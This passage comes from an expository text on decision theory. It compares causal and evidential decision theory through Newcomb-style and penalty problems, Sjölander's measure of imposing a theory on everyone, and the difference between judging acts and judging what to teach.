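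Causal theories differ on this choice because neither act dominates. Gallow's version of CDT recommends saying "Up" on tails as well. Its followers' answers therefore never reveal how the coin landed, so all four "Up" payoffs are equally likely and average 127. Followers of EDT have the same evidence as Gallow's followers when they see tails, yet they end up poorer.

Weatherson doesn't treat this as a refutation of EDT. If the payoff of 400 were below 60, EDT would have the higher average. But that payoff is possible only on heads, where the theories agree, so it shouldn't affect which theory is right about tails. He concludes that evidentialists can't consistently use average riches to argue against CDT. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, also holds that the wealth of one-boxers doesn't vindicate EDT, because EDT's success doesn't carry over to other problems. In Evidential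 Blackmail, for example, payers lose far more on average than refusers.

### Imposing a theory on everyone

Sjölander complains that decision theorists argue about which theory does better without defining "better". He imagines a policy-maker who could make everyone follow a theory d, perhaps through education or regulation, and measures the theory by the average utility that would result, written E(U(d)).

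He shows that CDT does at least as well as EDT by this measure if two assumptions hold:

1. People have correct estimates of whatever their theory uses. Followers of EDT know the average result among people who perform each act, and followers of CDT know the average result of making everyone perform it.
2. A person's theory affects her utility only through the act it leads her to choose.

The proof starts from the fact that, given correct estimates, everyone who follows the same theory, whether EDT or CDT, chooses the same act. By the second assumption, imposing either theory has the same result as making everyone perform the act it recommends. CDT by definition recommends the act for which this result is best. Only a theory that recommends different acts to different people, such as Sjölander's personal decision theory, can do better than CDT.

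The second assumption can fail in Newcomb's problem, because a person's theory may influence the prediction. If someone changed everyone's theory, the predictions might change if they were based on eye movements, body language or brain activity, but not if they were based only on age and sex.

Let x be the small prize and z the large one. Let p_C be the share of people whom the predictor would expect to take both boxes if everyone followed CDT, and p_E the share if everyone followed EDT. Assume the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box. The average winnings are then

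CDT: x + (1 − p_C) · z

EDT: (1 − p_E) · z

Let Δ = p_C − p_E, the amount by which changing everyone's theory shifts the prediction. CDT does better when x > Δ · z, or

Δ < x / z

In the standard problem, x / z = 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.001.

For the penalty problem, let p_C and p_E be the shares of people whom the predictor would expect to refuse. The average losses are p_C · L under CDT and c + p_E · L under EDT, so CDT does better when

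Δ < c / L

which is again 0.001 for a demand of $1,000 and a penalty of $1 million. If p_C and p_E average one half, the results are:

| Δ | Average loss if everyone follows CDT | Average loss if everyone follows EDT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| 0.001 | 500,500 | 500,500 |
| 0.01 | 505,000 | 496,000 |
| 0.8 | 900,000 | 101,000 |

EDT therefore does better if teaching it instead of CDT would save more than one person in 1,000 from the penalty. If the demand were $300,000, teaching EDT would have to save more than 300 in 1,000.

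EDT recommends complying when 2R − 1 > c / L, which is the same condition with 2R − 1 in place of Δ. At R = 0.9, the predictor has expected refusal 80 percentage points more often among people who refused than among people who complied. Δ measures how much the prediction would change if someone *made* people into refusers. If the predictor looks only at where people grew up, 2R − 1 could be 0.8 while Δ is zero. Teaching everyone EDT would then cost each person $1,000 and prevent no penalties. Δ would also be zero if the teaching came after the prediction.

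These comparisons cover only theories under which everyone performs the same act. Sjölander notes that a theory under which people choose at random might do better than both EDT and CDT. Suppose the predictor penalises only people who are more likely than not to refuse. If everyone refused with probability 0.49, nobody would suffer the penalty, and the average loss would be $510 instead of the $1,000 that compliers pay.

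### Judging acts or judging training

The measure gives a policy-maker a good reason to teach EDT when Δ is above c / L. It doesn't follow that complying is the better act for someone facing the demand, because teaching a theory and complying with a demand have different effects. A policy-maker who follows CDT could teach EDT to reduce penalties while believing that her students pay $1,000 for nothing when they comply. Similarly, comparing interventions on an agent's decision rule can lead us to favour an act that CDT rejects once the rule has affected the prediction.

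Sjölander also points out that a theory might affect people's lives in ways unrelated to their choices. Following CDT might make people so introspective that they become unhappy, even if it always led them to the best act. By his measure this would count against CDT, although it would have no bearing on whether CDT's advice was correct.

An evidentialist may object that the measure is itself causal. It compares the results of intervening on people's theories, so that CDT wins under the two assumptions follows almost directly from how Sjölander defines the measure and the theory. One could instead compare how people who already follow each theory have fared. If the predictor looked only at where people grew up, EDT could come out $799,000 ahead on this comparison while CDT came out $1,000 ahead on Sjölander's measure.

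His measure is the more useful of the two for someone who is actually deciding what to teach, and a policy-maker who follows EDT would usually agree. Her choice of curriculum is no evidence of where her students grew up, so she too would expect teaching EDT to cost each of them $1,000 without preventing any penalties. But a student facing the demand may have no evidence of her own classification other than her choice. She could accept everything the policy-maker believes about teaching and still regard refusing as strong evidence that she will be penalized.
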